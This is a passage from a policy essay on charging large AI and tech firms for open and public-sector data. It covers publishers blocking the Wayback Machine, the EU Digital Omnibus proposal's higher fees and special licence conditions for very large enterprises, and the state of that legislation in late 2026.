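The legal cost of copying can be very large when copyright applies, as Anthropic's settlement showed, though that risk had not stopped the company from copying pirated books. A library with public-domain texts cannot make a comparable threat, so it has to make its file cheaper, cleaner or easier to use than the alternatives.

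Existing services partly support both men. Some large companies pay for Wikimedia's feed although the text is free, so they value a reliable service. But the crawlers at kernel.org don't use a free bulk copy that would be easier to get. Their operators are not comparing costs as Keller assumes, perhaps because they run the same program on every website and have not adapted it to this one.

Hansen's division into good and bad actors also leaves out companies that comply because breaking an agreement would embarrass them or worry their customers. These companies are most likely to pay the library, and they are also the large firms that Keller wants to charge. Sag argues that companies sometimes buy licences to get access, so a steward may be able to sell access even where it cannot control use. The conditions would probably have little effect on an anonymous firm that collects texts from anywhere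 and sells them on.

His prediction about researchers has better support, since doubts about Celera's terms seem to have kept some geneticists from using its data. A steward can reduce this harm by giving researchers clear permissions. It is harder for the steward to measure how many companies evade its terms, because companies that pay are often named in announcements, while those that copy without permission have good reason not to disclose it.

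A report from ODECO, a European research project on open data, takes a more favourable view of legal obstacles. According to data.europa.eu's *Navigating legal challenges in AI training*, the project analysed 41 legal cases, interviewed AI researchers, and concluded that such "frictions" can be necessary checks on well-resourced companies that take data without giving much back. Hansen objects that such checks may restrain the wrong people.

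### When sites block every bot

Some publishers have responded to AI crawlers by blocking crawlers unrelated to AI training. The New York Times and Reddit have stopped the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, from saving their sites. Mark Graham, who runs it, calls the archive "collateral damage" in the conflict between publishers and AI companies. He says that few news organisations have blocked it, and that a journalist who investigated the blocking found no publisher with evidence that AI companies were exploiting the archive's copies.

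The technology writer Mike Masnick suggests in the Internet Archive discussion that some publishers block the archive because they worry that AI companies they are negotiating with could get the same articles from it. A library that sells its corpus would have the same reason to distrust anyone else who holds a copy.

People who need old pages bear the losses. Graham says the archive holds almost half a million articles from MTV News, whose website has disappeared, and articles from Apple Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper that closed under political pressure. Wikipedia cites millions of news pages, a large share of which now exist only in the archive. A researcher at The New York Times told Graham that the staff had used the Wayback Machine to find material missing from the newspaper's own archives.

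The Internet Archive has tried to reassure publishers by limiting bulk access and request rates while leaving single pages open to readers. This is close to what Keller recommends for libraries. Albert points out that the operators of a small website may know only that their bandwidth costs have soared, and may lack the expertise to tell an archive's crawler from an AI company's. Blocking all crawlers is then the easiest choice, but if the site later closes, nobody outside the organisation will have a copy.

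## The European proposal to charge very large firms for public data

A European public body has less freedom than a private website to turn away users it distrusts. Under the Open Data Directive of 2019, people may re-use the traffic counts, court judgments and statistics that public bodies hold, normally for free. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception that would let any public body ask more of very large companies than of other users, as Paul Keller wants libraries to do.

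### What the 2019 rules allow

The Directive's basic rule is that "the re-use of documents shall be free of charge", where "documents" includes data. A public body may recover only its marginal costs. COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data* lists these as the costs of copying, supplying and distributing the data and, where necessary, of removing personal details or protecting business secrets.

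If a road agency spends €10 million a year on traffic-counting sensors and €50 on sending someone a copy of the figures, it may charge at most €50 for the copy, whether the customer is a cycling club or Google.

Libraries, museums and archives are exempt from this limit, as are public bodies that have to earn a substantial part of their own budget. They may also recover what they spent on collecting, producing and storing the data, plus a reasonable return on the investment, but their total income may not exceed that sum. A European public library could therefore already charge for a corpus of scanned books.

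But the Directive forbids discrimination between comparable kinds of re-use. A public body may charge for commercial use and give the data free for non-commercial use, because these count as different kinds. Two companies that build the same navigation app are making comparable use of the data, so the road agency cannot charge the larger one more because of its size. Keller's plan for libraries to charge by size seems to conflict with the current rules for the same reason.

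The Directive is less strict about licences. It asks governments to encourage standard licences, but these need not be open. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, reports that more public bodies have adopted Creative Commons licences anyway. These replaced national licences that were often incompatible with Wikipedia and similar projects.

### What the Commission would change

The exception is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several of the EU's digital laws. It would repeal the Open Data Directive and move its rules into the 2023 Data Act. Because the Data Act is a regulation, its rules apply directly in every EU country, whereas governments have to write a directive into national law.

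Article 32q(6) of the amended Data Act would let public bodies set higher charges for "very large enterprises". These charges could cover marginal costs, the costs of collecting, producing and storing the data, and a reasonable return on investment. The road agency could then charge a very large firm part of the €10 million, even though sending the file costs €50.

The list of costs resembles the one that already applies to libraries. But the Directive limits a library's total income, while the new paragraph sets out what a charge may cover and requires it to be proportionate. The new paragraph has no rule for dividing the same costs among several firms. If three firms each paid the full €10 million, they would pay for the sensors three times over. A court might find that disproportionate, but until then each public body would have to work out the shares itself.

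Article 32r(4) would let public bodies set "special conditions" in licences for very large enterprises that re-use their data. According to recital 25, the introductory paragraph that explains both changes, the conditions may concern fees or the purposes of re-use. The road agency could therefore let everyone use its figures for any purpose, except that very large firms could not train AI models on them. This power is much broader than the power to charge, because a firm could not pay to avoid such a ban.

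Both powers are optional, since the articles use the word "may", although Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, in its summary of the Commission's plans, describes the reform as ensuring that public bodies charge gatekeepers more. The articles also cover firms that are not gatekeepers. A public body has to consider a firm's economic power or its ability to acquire data, and designation as a gatekeeper is only the clearest sign of either. A wealthy AI developer without that designation could count as very large, and perhaps a bank or a carmaker could too.

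Article 32r(4) sets no staff or revenue threshold for a very large firm. In comments to the Council of the EU, the Czech government warned against letting each country define the term itself. A carmaker could otherwise count as very large in Austria but not in the Czech Republic, and would have to check its status in all 27 member states before combining their traffic data.

### The Commission's reasons

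Recital 25 contrasts start-ups and smaller firms, which "struggle to re-use data and documents", with a few companies that have gained power by accumulating data and the technology to profit from it. Keller recognised the argument of *The Paradox of Open* in this contrast. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims, according to its introductory memorandum, to stop such companies from using their market power to harm competition and innovation.

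The memorandum's passage on the charges offers no evidence that any gatekeeper has used public data against a rival, and it doesn't estimate how many public bodies would charge or how much they would collect. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission invited comments for four weeks in autumn 2025, on subjects ranging from data rules to cookies and cybersecurity. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports from the German news site netzpolitik.org, says the Commission carried out no comprehensive impact assessment. The Czech government asked for more information to justify recital 25.

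Existing research only partly supports the charges. In Koski's study of architects and engineers, cheap map data helped only the small firms. If that holds more widely, higher charges would do large firms little harm, but free data would not be the source of their power either. Koski's firms were very different from Google, though, so the result is weak evidence about companies that can combine public data with huge collections of their own.

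Since 2003 EU law has required the same terms for comparable uses, but these two articles would allow different terms for the same use. The Commission describes the amendments in the package as "technical in their nature" and not meant to change the aims of the existing laws, which is hard to accept here.

### Charges without special licences

Keller responded for Open Future in December 2025. He welcomed the higher charges, because public bodies already use fees to manage access and a higher fee for the largest firms does not change the terms for anyone else. He opposed the special licence conditions, because they would weaken standard licences and public bodies can charge more without them.

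After criticising the licence conditions, COMMUNIA proposes in *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026) to delete Article 32r(4), strengthen the rule on standard licences in Article 32r(3) and rely on the charges in Article 32q(6). Google and a cycling club would then get the traffic figures under the same open licence, but Google would pay more for the bulk download or the API.

In July 2026 more than 30 civil-society organisations asked members of the European Parliament to protect standard open licences (COMMUNIA, *Open letter*, 2026). Open Future signed the letter and still welcomed the higher fees (Open Future, *Civil Society Calls on the European Parliament to Protect Open Licenses*, 2026). So two of the best-known defenders of open data in Europe accept that a firm's size can affect the price. This is a concession, because a share of the €10 million would be far above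 the reproduction cost that the Open Definition allows.

Public opinion may make the special licences hard to defeat. In *Non-CRA*, a discussion on a mailing list about EU software rules, a participant said Creative Commons had kept hearing the same view at its public events on AI: "yes, I want to share, but not with trillion dollar companies". The participant, who was careful not to speak for the organisation, expected this feeling to be even stronger in the EU because so many of the biggest firms are American.

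#### Who else a special licence would affect

A condition aimed at Google can also affect people unconnected to it. Brando Benifei, who drafted an opinion on the Omnibus for the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, tried to prevent this. His amendment 60, quoted in COMMUNIA's *JURI rapporteur tries to save open government data*, would bar special conditions that "restrict or negatively affect" re-use by researchers, non-commercial users or open knowledge projects.

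Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, accepts only CC0 data, so a public agency could not protect Wikidata's access to its data and also keep charging very large firms for it. If a land agency gives Wikidata its place names under CC0, Google can take them from Wikidata without paying. If Google must still pay the agency, the names are not under CC0 and Wikidata has to refuse them.

*Protect access to Europe's public sector data*, published by EIFL, which works with libraries, predicts more red tape for start-ups, although the conditions would not apply to them. The prediction is reasonable for start-ups with large customers. A start-up that sold Amazon a traffic forecast built from the agency's figures would have to find out whether Amazon needed a special licence. It would have to ask again if a gatekeeper offered to buy the start-up.

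#### A milder kind of special condition

Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, took part in the same mailing-list discussion. A reply in *Non-CRA* (2025) that appears to be his points out that special conditions don't have to be harsher than the ordinary ones. A public body could publish data under CC BY-SA for everyone and sell a second licence to very large firms that don't want to credit the source or share their adaptations.

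This is dual licensing, and large firms could still use the free licence, so the data would remain open. COMMUNIA's claim that open licences and special conditions cannot coexist is therefore too broad, though it holds for conditions that take away a freedom the licence grants.

Reda's version would probably earn the most from firms that merge public data into products they want to keep proprietary, such as commercial maps. It would earn less from AI developers, because it is uncertain whether share-alike obligations apply to trained models. It would also keep the data out of Wikidata, which does not accept CC BY-SA. Article 32r(4) would not require a public body to choose the mild version over a ban.

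### Whether a large firm would have to pay

Very large firms can avoid the charge if the data has an open licence, because the licence lets anybody who has the data pass it on. A researcher can download the road agency's archive for free and post it online, and Google can copy it from there without paying the agency. Neither has broken a licence or a contract.

COMMUNIA and Open Future treat the charge as a fee for supplying the data, not for the right to use it. This fits open licences better than the Commission's wording, which refers to charges "for the re-use of data and documents". CC BY grants its permissions free of royalties, so a public body that uses it cannot charge for re-use but can still charge for delivery.

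A large firm can avoid a delivery charge by copying openly licensed data from a third party, which carries no legal risk, so it will pay only for what the official source does better. Once a good copy of a finished collection is online, such as scanned newspapers or last year's traffic counts, the official source has almost nothing extra to offer. But a copy of a live feed goes out of date within minutes, and Wikimedia Enterprise has found that some firms will pay for speed and reliability.

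Even a live feed can be resold for less than the agency charges. If the road agency asks five very large firms for €1 million each per year, a small company that receives the same feed free could spend €400,000 a year passing it along and charge the five firms €200,000 each.

| | The agency's feed | The small company's relay |
|---|---|---|
| Price for each large firm | €1 million | €200,000 |
| Total paid by the five firms | €5 million | €1 million |
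| The agency's income | €5 million | Nothing |

The relay makes a profit of €600,000, and the large firms together save €4 million. To win the firms back, the agency would have to lower its price to about €200,000 plus whatever they would pay extra for the official source. Limiting the number of requests would not help much, since the relay needs to receive the feed only once.

The agency has two ways to stop the relay, and both affect small users. It could forbid everyone to pass the feed on, but then the feed would no longer be open data. Or it could offer a slower version free and sell the fast one. Everyone would keep the right to share, but a start-up that needs live traffic speeds would also have to pay. If the agency exempted the start-up from paying, the start-up could relay the fast feed to others.

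The 2019 Directive already provides for a list of "high-value" datasets, including weather readings, maps and company registers, which public bodies must supply free through an API and, where relevant, in bulk. A service charge on large firms could apply to these datasets only if the law made an exception.

#### Whether a special licence closes the gap

A special licence would work better than a service charge where the public body owns a right in the data. If a museum holds the copyright in its photographs, its conditions apply to every copy, including one a company finds on someone else's website.

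Copyright does not cover traffic counts or place names, and the Directive limits how public bodies may use the database right. The new conditions might loosen that limit. If they did not, the special licence would be only a contract, and the agency would again have to ban everyone from resharing the data.

Public bodies therefore have to choose between a fee that raises a modest income but that firms can avoid, and restrictions that also affect small users. The fee seems better for most government data, because taxpayers have already paid for the sensors and the agency would collect the data anyway. A library that needs fees to scan its books has more to lose if firms get the scans without paying.

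Keller's position is less settled than his response to the Omnibus suggests. He defends standard licences that let anyone share government data, but accepts a ban on resharing libraries' bulk files because the fees depend on it. Public libraries come under the same EU rules as road agencies, so if Parliament deletes Article 32r(4), a library that wants to apply his scheme to scanned public-domain books will have to justify the ban under the general rules, which require conditions to be proportionate and non-discriminatory.

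### The state of the legislation in December 2026

Both the European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal. In Parliament, the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for it. Their lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, published a draft report in June 2026. According to COMMUNIA's *Draft Digital Omnibus report*, the draft would shorten exclusive book-scanning deals like Google's but leave the special licence conditions unchanged.

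Other members of the two committees then proposed to remove those conditions. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), from a Greek organisation for open technologies, describes the amendments:

| Text | Effect on Article 32r(4) |
|---|---|
| Draft report by Salla and Kaljurand | Leaves the Commission's wording unchanged |
| Amendments 831 to 834, from the Socialists, the liberal Renew group, the Greens and the Left | Delete the paragraph |
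| Amendment 835, from the centre-right European People's Party | Keeps the paragraph but allows only higher charges for very large firms |
| Benifei's draft opinion for the legal affairs committee | Keeps special conditions, with protection for researchers, non-commercial users and open knowledge projects |

All five groups supported some form of Amendments 826 to 830, which would strengthen open-data principles elsewhere in Article 32r. Together the groups hold a majority of Parliament's seats, so a compromise that allows higher charges without special licences looks likely. The legal affairs committee, which only advises, is less favourable. The open letter reached Parliament after that committee's deadline, and only two committee members proposed stronger open-data rules. Their amendments, 221 to 226, would still let public bodies set special terms for some users.

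The two committees have more than 1,800 amendments to consider. Most of the controversy concerns personal data, and the outcome for public data may depend on bargains over other parts of the package. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

The member states also took longer than planned. They expected to agree in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. They reached a negotiating position on 21 October. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes it as a simplification of the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. The text, document ST 14756/26, is 179 pages long.

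Press reports led with other subjects. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) focused on cookies, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) focused on trade secrets and the use of personal data for AI training. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) focused on the definition of personal data. These headlines do not show whether the governments kept Articles 32q(6) and 32r(4) as the Commission wrote them.

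Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). It can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that, and any part of the proposal may still change. Until a new law applies, the road agency has to offer Google the file at the same €50 price as the cycling club.
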